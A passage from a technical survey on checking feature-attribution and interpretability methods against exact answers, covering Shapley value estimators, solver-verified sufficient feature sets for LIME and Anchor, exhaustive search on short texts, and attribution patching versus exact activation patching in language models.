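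Exact values are feasible for tree models with many features because the calculation can be split up by leaf. An ensemble of 100 trees, each at most four questions deep, has at most 1,600 leaves, and whether an input reaches a given leaf depends on at most four features. Each leaf is therefore a small game with at most 16 subsets. If the trees' outputs add up to the prediction, the credits from these games add up to the credits for the whole ensemble. This takes at most 25,600 subset checks, even if the ensemble uses 101 features and has 2.5 × 10^30 subsets overall. TreeSHAP does this calculation more efficiently. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists exact algorithms for several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and graph neural networks. *TokenShapley* (2025) points to one for nearest-neighbour models, which predict from the most similar stored examples.

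Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, used TreeSHAP to test a modified KernelSHAP that they called Leverage SHAP. It first picks a subset size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. They proved that a number of model runs roughly proportional to *n* log *n* brings the regression close to its best possible fit. For the tests they trained ensembles of 100 trees of depth 4 with XGBoost, a popular tree-learning program, on eight data sets. They measured the relative squared error, which is the squared distance between the estimated and exact values divided by the squared length of the exact ones. These are medians over 100 runs on five of the data sets, with a budget of ten model runs per feature:

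| Data set | Features | KernelSHAP | Optimized KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 8 | 0.0177 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Correlated | 60 | 0.0405 | 0.0085 | 0.0048 |
| Independent | 60 | 0.0207 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.0380 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
| Communities | 101 | 0.0876 | 0.0161 | 0.0092 |

The optimized KernelSHAP is the version in the widely used SHAP software library. It pairs subsets and avoids repeating them. The errors look smaller than they are because they are squared. On Communities, Leverage SHAP's median error of 0.0092 means that its estimate is off by about 10 percent of the length of the vector of exact Shapley values, compared with 13 percent for the optimized KernelSHAP and 30 percent for the plain KernelSHAP.

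Musco and Witter varied the budget from 5 to 160 runs per feature, and plain KernelSHAP had the highest error throughout. The other two methods became exact up to rounding once the budget approached the total number of subsets, which happens early on small inputs. The iris data set has four features and therefore 16 subsets, so ten runs per feature are already enough to cover them all, and the near-zero error there is not evidence of how accurate sampling is.

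In a separate comparison, paired sampling reduced the error by a factor of about four or more at every budget. Leverage SHAP's new sampling rule helped less, halving the optimized version's error on average. For some years nobody could fully explain why pairing helps so much.

### Why pairing works

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that if a value function has no interactions among more than two features, a single ordering of the features and its reverse give the exact Shapley values. The SHAP library's manual already mentioned this, but they could find no published proof.

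Consider *v* = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃, where each *x* is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Adding the features in the order 1, 2, 3 gives them credits of 0, 1 and 1. The reverse order gives 2 to feature 1 and nothing to the others. The averages, 1, 1/2 and 1/2, are the exact Shapley values. They match because the credit for an interaction goes to whichever of its two features is added later. Reversing the order gives that credit to the other feature, so each gets half on average, which is its exact share.

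The argument fails with three-way interactions. The earlier game, in which feature 1 needs feature 2 or feature 3, is *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₃ − *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃. The order 1, 2, 3 gives features 1, 2 and 3 contributions of 0, 1 and 0, and the reverse order gives them 1, 0 and 0. The averages are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the exact values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Features 2 and 3 get different credit even though they play identical roles. The last term causes the error. It should be split equally among the three features, but the middle feature gets no share because it is never last in either order.

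A benchmark with only pairwise interactions would therefore show no error for this tool, however poorly it handled more complicated ones. In Mayer and Wüthrich's example, features 1 and 2 interact only with each other, while features 3, 4 and 5 interact as a group. One order and its reverse gave the exact values for the first two features. For the other three they gave −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, when the exact values are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78, although the total for the group was still correct. Paired KernelSHAP lacks this property, and with 100 sampled pairs it did not give exact values even for the first two features.

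The theorem also suggests a check for models too large for exact Shapley values. If two different orders, each averaged with its reverse, give different values, the model must have interactions among three or more features. In the three-feature game, the orders 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 disagree in this way. Agreement between a few orders is weaker evidence that there are no such interactions, because other orders might still disagree.

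For more general value functions, suppose that *P* is the set of features before feature *i* in some order and *Q* is the set of those after it. The order and its reverse together credit feature *i* with

[*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*Q*)] + [*v*(*Q* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]

Each bracket is the difference between the values of a subset and its complement, so the Shapley value depends only on such differences. Anything that contributes equally to both cancels within each pair, whereas unpaired sampling removes it only by averaging over many samples. Pairing also simplifies two-way interactions, because *x*₁*x*₂ − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, which a regression with one score per feature fits exactly.

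In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved that paired KernelSHAP returns the same values as a paired regression that also models every two-way interaction. Three-way interactions are therefore the simplest that can cause errors in paired KernelSHAP. The same paper conjectured that a paired regression with three-way interactions returns the same values as one that also models four-way interactions, and so on. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) proved this conjecture in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*.

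### Newer estimators and language-model inputs

The two 2026 papers also introduced estimators that model these interactions directly. PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features to KernelSHAP's regression. OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator*, fits decision trees to the sampled outputs to find the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features. It then includes only those interactions in the regression.

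To test OddSHAP, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues needed exact references for neural networks as well as trees. They ran DistilBERT, a small language model, on all 16,384 subsets of 14-token excerpts from film reviews (a token is a word or part of a word). They also ran an image classifier on all 65,536 subsets of images cut into 16 patches. For tables of data they used tree models and TreeSHAP. The figures below are mean squared errors divided by Leverage SHAP's error on the same task, with roughly 100 model runs per feature, so a value below 1 is an improvement:

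| Estimator | Film reviews, 14 tokens | Images, 16 patches | Estate (trees), 15 features | Cancer (trees), 30 features | Crime (trees), 101 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 8.1 | 3.4 | 16 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| RegressionMSR | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 9.4 | 0.75 |
| FFD-RD | 21 | 15 | 0.005 | 0.02 | – |
| OddSHAP | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

FFD-RD assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. Its error was a fiftieth of Leverage SHAP's on the Cancer trees but 21 times Leverage SHAP's on film reviews. Fumagalli and colleagues conclude that these interactions are mostly negligible in the tree models but strong in the neural networks. Exact answers for many features are easiest to get on trees, but someone who tested only on trees would have wrongly recommended FFD-RD for language models.

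Tree benchmarks can also favour methods that use trees themselves. RegressionMSR fits a tree model to the sampled outputs and then corrects the remaining error. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues point out that this gives RegressionMSR an inherent advantage on tabular benchmarks whose models are all trees.

Current applications are far larger than the 14-token test. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) uses KernelSHAP to estimate how 100 adjectives affect language models. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses it for models that take both images and text, with inputs of thousands of tokens. Full enumeration is impossible in both cases. The film-review results are encouraging for these uses, but they come from one small model and very short texts. Longer inputs allow interactions among many more tokens.

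Another option is to make the problem smaller. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) divides credit for a summary among its source documents. For each subset of documents, one language model call writes a new summary and another evaluates it. The paper's method, Cluster Shapley, groups the documents and computes exact Shapley values for the groups, but the resulting values for individual documents are still approximations. For a given number of subsets, it had the best overall accuracy of the methods compared.

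### Two exact answers for the same model

An exact reference is correct only for the value function used to compute it. Suppose a bank has data on ten applicants. Four have both a job and savings, one has only a job, and five have neither. A decision tree splits first on job and then on savings, and it approves applicants who have both. How much does each feature contribute to an approval?

The interventional value function, a common choice, fills in an absent feature with values from all ten applicants. When only the job is known, the expected approval rate is 0.4, because four of the ten have savings. Another version, which the original TreeSHAP uses, follows the tree and averages over the training examples that reached each branch. Four of the five applicants with a job have savings, so this version gives 0.8 when only the job is known. Both versions give 0.4 when neither feature is known,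 0.5 when only savings are known and 1 when both are.

| Value function | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Following the tree | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Both rows are exact Shapley values, but they rank the two features in opposite orders. Mayer and Wüthrich note that TreeSHAP usually gives different results from the sampling tools because those tools typically use the interventional version. If a researcher scored a sampling tool against the wrong row, even a perfect estimate would look inaccurate, and more samples would not help.

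A careful benchmark therefore gives the estimator and the reference the same value function. The *PolySHAP* tests used the tree-following version for both, and the OddSHAP tests used the interventional version for both, with 50 background examples. Error figures from the two papers are not directly comparable, even for data sets with the same name.

### Exact answers for database queries

In *Computing the Shapley Value of Facts in Query Answering* (2021), Deutch, Frost and colleagues calculated how much each fact in a database contributes to the answer to a query. In their example, the facts are eight flights, and the query asks whether someone can get from the United States to France with at most one connection. The only direct flight has an exact Shapley value of about 0.41. Flights on connecting routes get 0.11 or 0.08, and a flight on no valid route gets 0.

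To get exact Shapley values for real databases, Deutch and colleagues wrote each answer's dependence on the facts as a logical formula, then used a program called a knowledge compiler to convert the formula into a form that allows fast counting. With a time limit of one hour per step, this worked for 99.96 percent of 95,636 answers from a film database, but only 84.43 percent of 167 answers from TPC-H, a standard business benchmark. Nearly all the failures came from running out of memory.

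They then tested three fast methods, KernelSHAP, permutation sampling and their own heuristic, CNF Proxy. CNF Proxy scores a fact by how often it appears in the formula and how many alternatives it has. KernelSHAP gave the most accurate values, but CNF Proxy ranked the facts better and usually took milliseconds. With 50 samples per fact, KernelSHAP found 96 percent of the ten most important facts on average, and CNF Proxy found 97 percent.

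Those averages cover only answers for which the exact computation succeeded. It failed on every answer for two of the TPC-H queries, so the accuracy figures exclude them. Among the solved answers, accuracy fell as the number of facts they depend on grew. For answers that depend on 201 to 400 facts, KernelSHAP with 20 samples per fact found 63 percent of the top ten, permutation sampling found 48 percent and CNF Proxy found 83 percent. The unsolved answers may well be harder still to approximate, and this selection problem affects exact benchmarks in general.

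High average accuracy also did not prevent serious individual errors. In the flight example, CNF Proxy gives the direct flight, the most important fact, a score of 0. Sampling was sometimes slower than exact computation. For one film query, computing exact values for all the answers took 27,600 seconds, while KernelSHAP with 50 samples per fact took 58,161.

### The objection to exact Shapley values

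Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can rank features misleadingly. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some set of features that fixes the prediction and has no unnecessary members. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value, a relevant feature can have a value of zero, and an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

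A model with two yes-or-no features can produce all three problems. Suppose it outputs 1 whenever *x*₁ = 1. When *x*₁ = 0, it outputs 4 if *x*₂ = 0 and 0 if *x*₂ = 1. For the input (1, 1), the model predicts 1, and *x*₁ = 1 alone guarantees that output. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 1.5. Learning *x*₁ first lowers the expected output from 1.5 to 1, but learning it after *x*₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. These effects cancel, so *x*₁ gets a Shapley value of 0, and *x*₂ gets −0.5.

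*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) argues that if the exact values can mislead, no approximation of them, including a sampled one, can guarantee a sound ranking. It also cites experiments by Huang and Marques-Silva that found little or no correlation between exact Shapley values and the output of the SHAP tool. This finding is hard to reconcile with the small errors that Musco and Witter measured. A difference in value functions may explain the conflict, given how far apart the two exact answers for the bank are.

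One possible reply is that the Shapley value is correct in this example. It divides up the difference between this prediction and the average one, and *x*₁ does push the expected output down in one order and up in the other. Finding which features guarantee the prediction is a different task. On this view, the example is a case of objective mismatch, and it counts against using Shapley values for that task but not against using them to divide up the difference.

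It is also unclear how common such cases are in practice. The evidence in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* came from listing all functions of a certain kind, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that this method does not scale beyond a few features. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) responds to the related criticism that the examples had only discrete outputs by constructing misleading cases with continuous inputs and outputs. These cases show that the problem can occur in more kinds of model, but not how often training produces it.

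In *The Explanation Game*, the critics Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) propose keeping Shapley values but changing the definition of the scores. Such a change can make a large difference in the two-feature model. If the value function is 1 when the present features fix the prediction and 0 otherwise, *x*₁ gets a Shapley value of 1 and *x*₂ gets 0.

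## Sufficient feature sets: fast explanations checked by logic solvers and full search

Some critics of Shapley values would rather know which features guarantee a prediction. A sufficient feature set is a set of input features whose values fix the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains "lottery" or contains both "free" and "prize", and a message has all three words. "Lottery" alone is a sufficient set for that message, and so are "free" and "prize" together.

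Both sets are minimal, because dropping any word from either would break the guarantee, but only the first is as small as possible. As with circuits, deleting one item at a time while the result still holds gives a minimal set but can miss the smallest. If the search deletes "lottery" first, it ends with the two-word set, which has an optimality gap of one word.

### How a solver tests an explanation

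To test a proposed set of features, a solver holds them at their actual values and looks for values of the other features that change the prediction. The set is sufficient if the solver proves that no such values exist. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used solvers this way to compute explanations in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2019), and then to check other tools in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019).

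The example is a small model that sorts animals into seven classes. Each class gets its score from one yes-or-no question, and the model picks the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Tail? | −0.0547 | 0.0079 |
| Bird | Feathers? | 0.2853 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | Six legs? | 0.1842 | −0.0552 |
| Fish | Fins? | 0.1946 | −0.0549 |
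| Invertebrate | Backbone? | −0.0550 | 0.1088 |
| Mammal | Milk? | 0.3615 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | Venomous? | 0.0290 | −0.0445 |

For a bear, giving milk alone is a sufficient set, because no other class can reach 0.3615. The model correctly classifies a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor, a popular explanation tool, listed four features as the reason: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad has the same four features, but the model classifies it as an amphibian because it has no tail and no venom. Hair and teeth don't appear in the model. The solver's explanation for the pit viper has six features: no feathers, no milk, no fins, not six legs, a backbone and a tail. It can leave out venom because even a reptile score of −0.0445 beats the other six classes when they are all at their lowest.

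### LIME and Anchor on five data sets

LIME runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show how important each feature is. Anchor looks for a short rule, such as "no milk and no fins", that nearly always preserves the prediction. A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), which introduced anchors, explains that nobody can compute this share exactly for an arbitrary model, so the tool estimates it by sampling. By default, Anchor aims for a precision of 95 percent.

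In the 2019 study, Ignatiev and colleagues checked both tools on 15,467 inputs from five data sets. The models were XGBoost ensembles with 50 trees per class, each three questions deep. LIME needs to be told how many features to return, so they gave it the size of a minimal set that the solver had already found. An explanation was incorrect if the solver found any counterexample to it. The solver then replaced incorrect Anchor explanations with smallest sufficient sets and shortened correct ones where it could, which gave the sizes in the last column:

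| Data set | Features | LIME incorrect | Anchor incorrect | Anchor's average size | Average size after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 12 | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Lending | 9 | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 15 | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 11 | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| German (credit) | 21 | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 6.3 |

Anchor's explanations were mostly too short. On the German credit data, they left out about four necessary features on average. Anchor rarely included unnecessary features in otherwise correct explanations (1.7 percent or less), but LIME's rate reached 20.6 percent on COMPAS.

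Ignatiev and colleagues also tried a faster repair, which drops features one at a time, starting with those Anchor did not choose. On the German data it produced sets of 9.0 features on average, 43 percent larger than the sets in the table. It took 8 seconds per input, compared with 63 seconds for a smallest set.

### Counting the exceptions

A single counterexample makes an explanation incorrect, even if it holds for millions of other inputs. Counting the inputs for which it holds also shows how often it is right. Anchor's rule for the pit viper fixes the answers to the model's questions about milk and fins and leaves the other five open, which gives 32 combinations of answers. The model predicts "reptile" only if the animal has a backbone, no feathers, some number of legs other than six, and a tail or venom or both. Three combinations meet those conditions, so the rule's precision is 3/32,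 or about 9 percent, if all combinations count equally.

Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the precision of Anchor's rules on real data sets. They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, with about 25 neurons per layer. They wrote the network, Anchor's rule and the set of valid inputs as one logical formula. A program then counted the formula's solutions with and without the requirement that the prediction stay the same. The rule's precision is the first count divided by the second.

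Exact counting was infeasible even for networks this small, so they used an approximate counter. The counter guarantees only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value at least 80 percent of the time, but its typical error in earlier studies was about 4 percent. Anchor's explanations were fairly accurate on some data sets and rather inaccurate on others.

### Possible inputs and likely inputs

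Half of the 32 combinations describe no real animal, because they have six legs and a backbone, or feathers and no backbone. Solvers normally count such inputs, but the heuristics are meant for inputs that are likely to occur. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022), for example, defines an anchor's precision over the data distribution, which gives impossible inputs zero probability. Part of the error that the solvers measured therefore comes from testing the heuristics on inputs they were not meant for.

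Ruling out the 16 impossible animals raises the precision of the pit viper rule from 3/32 to 3/16. It also shortens the solver's explanation from six features to five, because an animal with a backbone can't have six legs.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured the effect of such background knowledge on 62 versions of 24 data sets. They extracted rules that held without exception in the training data, such as "a husband is married", and had the solver ignore any counterexample that broke one. The table shows the average share of explanations that were correct, before and after they added the rules:

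| Tool | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Binarized networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6% → 31% | 38% → 61% | 8% → 48% |
| SHAP | 49% → 92% | 73% → 94% | 59% → 95% |
| Anchor | 24% → 74% | 14% → 73% | 7% → 70% |

Most of Anchor's apparent errors therefore depended on inputs that never occur in the data. The rules also shortened the solver's own explanations. On the Adult data, the smallest sufficient set for a binarized network fell from an average of 7.5 features to 3.0.

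SHAP's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a longer list of features is more likely to be correct, and a list of all the features always is. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues used every feature whose weight supported the prediction, which can be a long list. Most of the correct explanations from all three tools were not minimal, and many were much longer than necessary.

The higher figures may also be inflated. The rules held for about 99 percent of new inputs on average, but there were about 2,000 rules per data set. If each rule fails 1 percent of the time, a new input breaks about 20 of them on average, although the failures may be concentrated in a few unusual inputs. The solver would treat any real input that breaks a rule as impossible. On the other hand, Anchor's target is only 95 percent precision, so some of the remaining errors counted against it are exceptions that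 the target allows.

Other tests reduced the difference between the questions and still found errors. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) compared Anchor with exact precision on decision trees. For a fairer comparison, one version of the test gave Anchor uniformly sampled data, but its explanations were still not both short and precise, and they often included features that the tree had not used for that input. In *A Sea of Words* (2022), the standard version of Anchor for text included the word "indie" in four explanations of a model that ignores that word. An exhaustive version of the same method provably never does this, so the error probably comes from the search.

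A compromise is to ask for a set of features that preserves the prediction for at least a given share of inputs. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) give the example of a decision tree with three features and a threshold of 70 percent. Fixing the third feature alone preserves the prediction for 14 of 20 inputs, which is just enough. But a search that tries to drop the third feature first will do so, because the other two together reach 75 percent. It must then keep both, because they reach only 60 and 56 percent on their own. On binarized networks, allowing exceptions made explanations between one third and two thirds shorter.

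Such sets are harder to certify than strict ones. Fixing an extra feature never breaks a strict guarantee, but it can break a looser one by lowering the share of inputs that keep the prediction. Removing any single feature from a set can therefore break the guarantee even when removing several at once would not, so proving that a set is minimal may require checking every subset.

### The size of model that solvers can handle

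Exact methods are sometimes faster than approximate ones on models this small. Yu and colleagues' solver took an average of 0.2 seconds per explanation for binarized networks, compared with 11 seconds for Anchor and 16 for LIME. The largest network had hidden layers of 64, 32 and 24 neurons.

Finding the smallest sufficient sets is much harder for ordinary neural networks. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) describe it as infeasible even for toy examples. They got certified smallest sets by restricting themselves to neural additive models, which pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results. The most that a free feature can lower the total therefore doesn't depend on the other features.

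Fixing the features with the largest effects first therefore gives the smallest set, as in a linear model. Bassan and colleagues used a neural network verifier to rank the features by their maximum effects, then found the smallest set with a binary search.

They tested this on three standard tabular data sets and let the features vary only within a fixed distance of their original values. On breast cancer data, the smallest sets had 4.0 features on average, while dropping features one at a time in a fixed order left 16.6. On FICO HELOC, a credit data set, the averages were 5.6 and 15.6. The exact method took between 36 seconds and about five minutes per explanation.

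Bassan and colleagues also replaced each call to the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31 percent of the resulting explanations on one credit data set and 25 percent on the other. Both methods checked the same range of inputs, so these failures occurred because the samples missed the extreme values.

Verifiers do not yet scale to state-of-the-art networks, as Bassan and colleagues acknowledge. For language models, researchers have instead used exhaustive search on short texts, with a weaker definition of sufficiency.

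### Full search over short texts

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, scored sets of words for the 2018 language model BERT on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it sees only those words (lower is better). Comprehensiveness is the drop when those words are missing (higher is better). Both scores measure the effect of hiding words, so unlike a solver's proof, they don't show what would happen if other words took their place.

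For the 500 shortest sentences in SST-2, a collection of film reviews, Hase and colleagues found the best sets by trying all of them. They compared these with LIME, Anchor and several search methods. Parallel local search starts from ten random sets and repeatedly swaps one word for another, keeping the swaps that improve the score. Taylor search uses the gradient to predict which swap will help most. These are the comprehensiveness scores, in percentage points of confidence:

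| Data set | Typical length | Exhaustive | Parallel local search | Random search | LIME | Taylor search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, shortest sentences | up to 10 tokens | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.1 | 52.4 | 45.7 |
| SNLI | 24 words | – | 88.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 | 73.2 |
| BoolQ | 120 words | – | 72.8 | 55.8 | 52.0 | 46.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 480 words | – | 56.3 | 42.8 | 47.6 | 42.0 |

Anchor scored only 30.0 on the short sentences, although it was not designed to maximize this score.

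The exact comparison shows real gaps for LIME and Taylor search, but it is a weak test of random search. A ten-token sentence has only 252 sets of five tokens, and each method could run the model 1,000 times, so random search was almost certain to find the best set. On BoolQ, random search fell 17 points behind local search. On the longest documents it also fell behind LIME, though the confidence intervals overlap. The short sentences were enough to identify the best method, but not to predict the size of its lead.

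On the short sentences, even the exactly optimal sets had a strange average sufficiency of −0.9 points, which means the model was slightly more confident after losing at least half of the sentence. Hase and colleagues argue that such scores partly reflect accidents of training. A model that was not trained on texts with missing words has not learned how to treat them, so its response depends on things like its random starting weights. They retrained the models on texts with randomly hidden words, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. The best possible sufficiency then rose to 2.7, which is a worse score, but the researchers consider it more meaningful because it depends more on what the model learned from its data.

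They also discuss a clear case of objective mismatch, in which a model reads a string of digits and decides whether it contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the fewest digits that preserve the answer "more 8s" returns a single 8, even though the model has counted all the 8s and 1s. Critics had used this example against search methods. Hase and colleagues reply that if the optimal solution is unsatisfying, the objective is at fault, not the search.

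### What remains of a metric that can be optimized

If sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure the quality of an explanation, it makes sense to optimize them directly, as Zhou and Shah (2022) did in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They ranked the words of film reviews by importance with beam search, which builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. The objective was comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, averaged over every cut-off point in the ranking. Beam search scored 0.720, LIME 0.649 and SHAP 0.578. Keeping only one partial ranking at each step still gave 0.697 and took 0.4 seconds, compared with almost 5 seconds for LIME.

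Beam search does not prove that its result is optimal, but the optimum must be at least 0.720, so LIME's optimality gap is at least 0.071. Zhou and Shah ruled out exhaustive search because the sentences average 19 words, which can be ranked in about 10^17 ways. However, the score at each cut-off depends only on which words rank above it, not on their order. Dynamic programming could therefore find the optimum with one model run per subset of words, or 524,288 runs for a 19-word sentence.

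Once a search can optimize a metric directly, a high score shows only that a tool optimizes the metric, not that it explains the model well. Zhou and Shah point out that any tool can come first on some metric, such as closeness to its own output. Occlusion scores each word by the effect of deleting it, so it gets a perfect 1.000 on a metric that compares a tool's scores with those effects. Such a metric defines what counts as a good explanation, and researchers have to show its value in some other way.

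The optimized explanations mostly did well on related metrics. For example, deleting words in the order given by beam search changed the model's prediction after 25 percent of the words were removed, on average, compared with 28 percent for LIME.

A stronger test uses information that the explanation tool doesn't have. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels and then planted words or sentences that revealed the label, so that a model could only succeed by using them. When the clue was a single added word, beam search, LIME and occlusion all found it every time. When the clue was an added sentence, they measured precision, the share of a method's top-ranked words that belonged to the clue. Beam search scored 92 percent and LIME 84 percent if only one class had clues, but 67 and 72 percent if both did. Removing one class's clue does not create the other's, so the words that most affect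 the score need not be the ones that the model relies on. The method that best optimized the metric was therefore not always the best at finding the planted clues. This kind of test covers only mechanisms simple enough to plant.

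## Effects of single components: gradient estimates against exhaustive patching

Finding a smallest sufficient set of components requires searching through combinations. Measuring each component's individual effect takes much less computation because it needs only one rerun per component, or 144 reruns for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. Researchers can therefore compute these effects exactly in models with billions of parameters, and they have used the results to test attribution patching and its successors.

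### The exact effect and its cost

Activation patching uses two prompts, *x* and *x*′, which usually differ in one detail, such as a name. Let *L* be a number computed from the model's output, such as the difference between its scores for two possible answers. The exact effect of component *n* is

*I*(*n*) = *L*(*x*, with *n* set to its value on *x*′) − *L*(*x*)

Attribution patching replaces the rerun with a linear estimate:

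*Î*(*n*) = [*n*(*x*′) − *n*(*x*)] · (gradient of *L* with respect to *n*, on prompt *x*)

In *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method, Nanda considers patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Exact patching would take 120,000 reruns, while attribution patching needs three passes for any number of components and is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses that researchers can then check with exact patching.

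Models have far more neurons than heads. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a 1,024-token prompt (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP\**). Patching all of them is impractical, but patching a single layer is feasible. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patched every neuron in three layers of models with 9, 14 and 32 billion parameters. In the smallest, Gemma-2-9B, patching the 14,336 neurons in one layer took one to two minutes per prompt.

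### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two situations where attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation. An attention head scores how well a vector for the current word, called the query, matches a vector for each earlier word, called a key. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its word is a sigmoid of its score, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends.

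Suppose the score is 6, which gives a weight of 0.998, and a patch lowers it to −2, which gives a weight of 0.119. The true change is −0.88. The slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is 0.0025 × (−8), or −0.02, which misses 98 percent of the effect. For the reverse patch, the slope at −2 is 0.105, so the estimate is 0.84, close to the true change of 0.88. The same pair of prompts can therefore give a good or a useless estimate, depending on which prompt supplies the gradient.

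The second situation is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99, or 0.01, which makes the component look a tenth as important as it is.

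AtP\*, the improved method, corrects for each problem. For queries and keys, it calculates the patched attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. In the sigmoid example, it starts from the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

To handle cancellation, AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect above passes through only one. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect, 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The method divides the sum, 1.10, by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the component's own layer, and gets 0.10. This matches the true total exactly only by coincidence, but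 the component no longer looks negligible. The method needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results.

### The cost of finding the most important components

Kramár and colleagues assumed that a researcher would use the estimates to decide what to patch first. They therefore scored each method by its cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes needed to estimate all the effects and then patch components in the estimated order until all of the true top *K* have been patched. Suppose the three most important components rank 1st, 2nd and 50th in the estimates. Verifying all three takes 50 patches, whereas a perfect ranking would take three. An unimportant component with a high estimate adds only one patch, but an important one with a low estimate can add thousands.

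They tested Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The components were neurons and the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, counted separately at each position. Because the score requires patching every component exactly, they used few prompts: one pair about cities and countries, one indirect object identification pair, one pair of random text excerpts, and two larger sets, one of them with 120 pairs.

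Attribution patching found the top components with less compute than every alternative tested, including patching components in random order and patching them in blocks. AtP\* improved on it further. On Pythia-12B, lowering the target from all of the top components to 90 percent of them showed that AtP\* had missed only a small minority. Random text was only somewhat harder than carefully matched prompts. Averaging over many prompts made the fix for cancellation less useful, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

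To compare model sizes, the researchers divided the compute each method needed by that of a perfect ranking and averaged over different values of *K*. They concluded that the approach works across the whole Pythia range, but did not rule out different behaviour in state-of-the-art models. On this summary measure, AtP\* looked worse than a version with only the attention repair because of its extra backward passes, even though it missed fewer important components. The study tested only the ranking, not how close the estimated effects were to the true ones.

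### A bound on what the estimate missed

A researcher who patches the top 1,024 components of a large model still doesn't know whether an important one was ranked lower. Kramár and colleagues proposed a statistical check that avoids patching the rest one by one. It patches random subsets of components and records the total effect of each subset, so every run provides data on every component. If subsets containing a component have an average effect of 0.52 and the others average 0.50, the component's own effect is about 0.02.

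For each component outside the top 1,024, a *t*-test then checks whether the data are compatible with a true effect at or above some threshold. The lowest threshold that the test can reject for all these components is an upper bound on the largest missed effect, at a chosen confidence level such as 99 percent. In one example, the bound revealed a large missed effect fairly early. In another, where no large effect had been missed, the bound kept falling with more samples.

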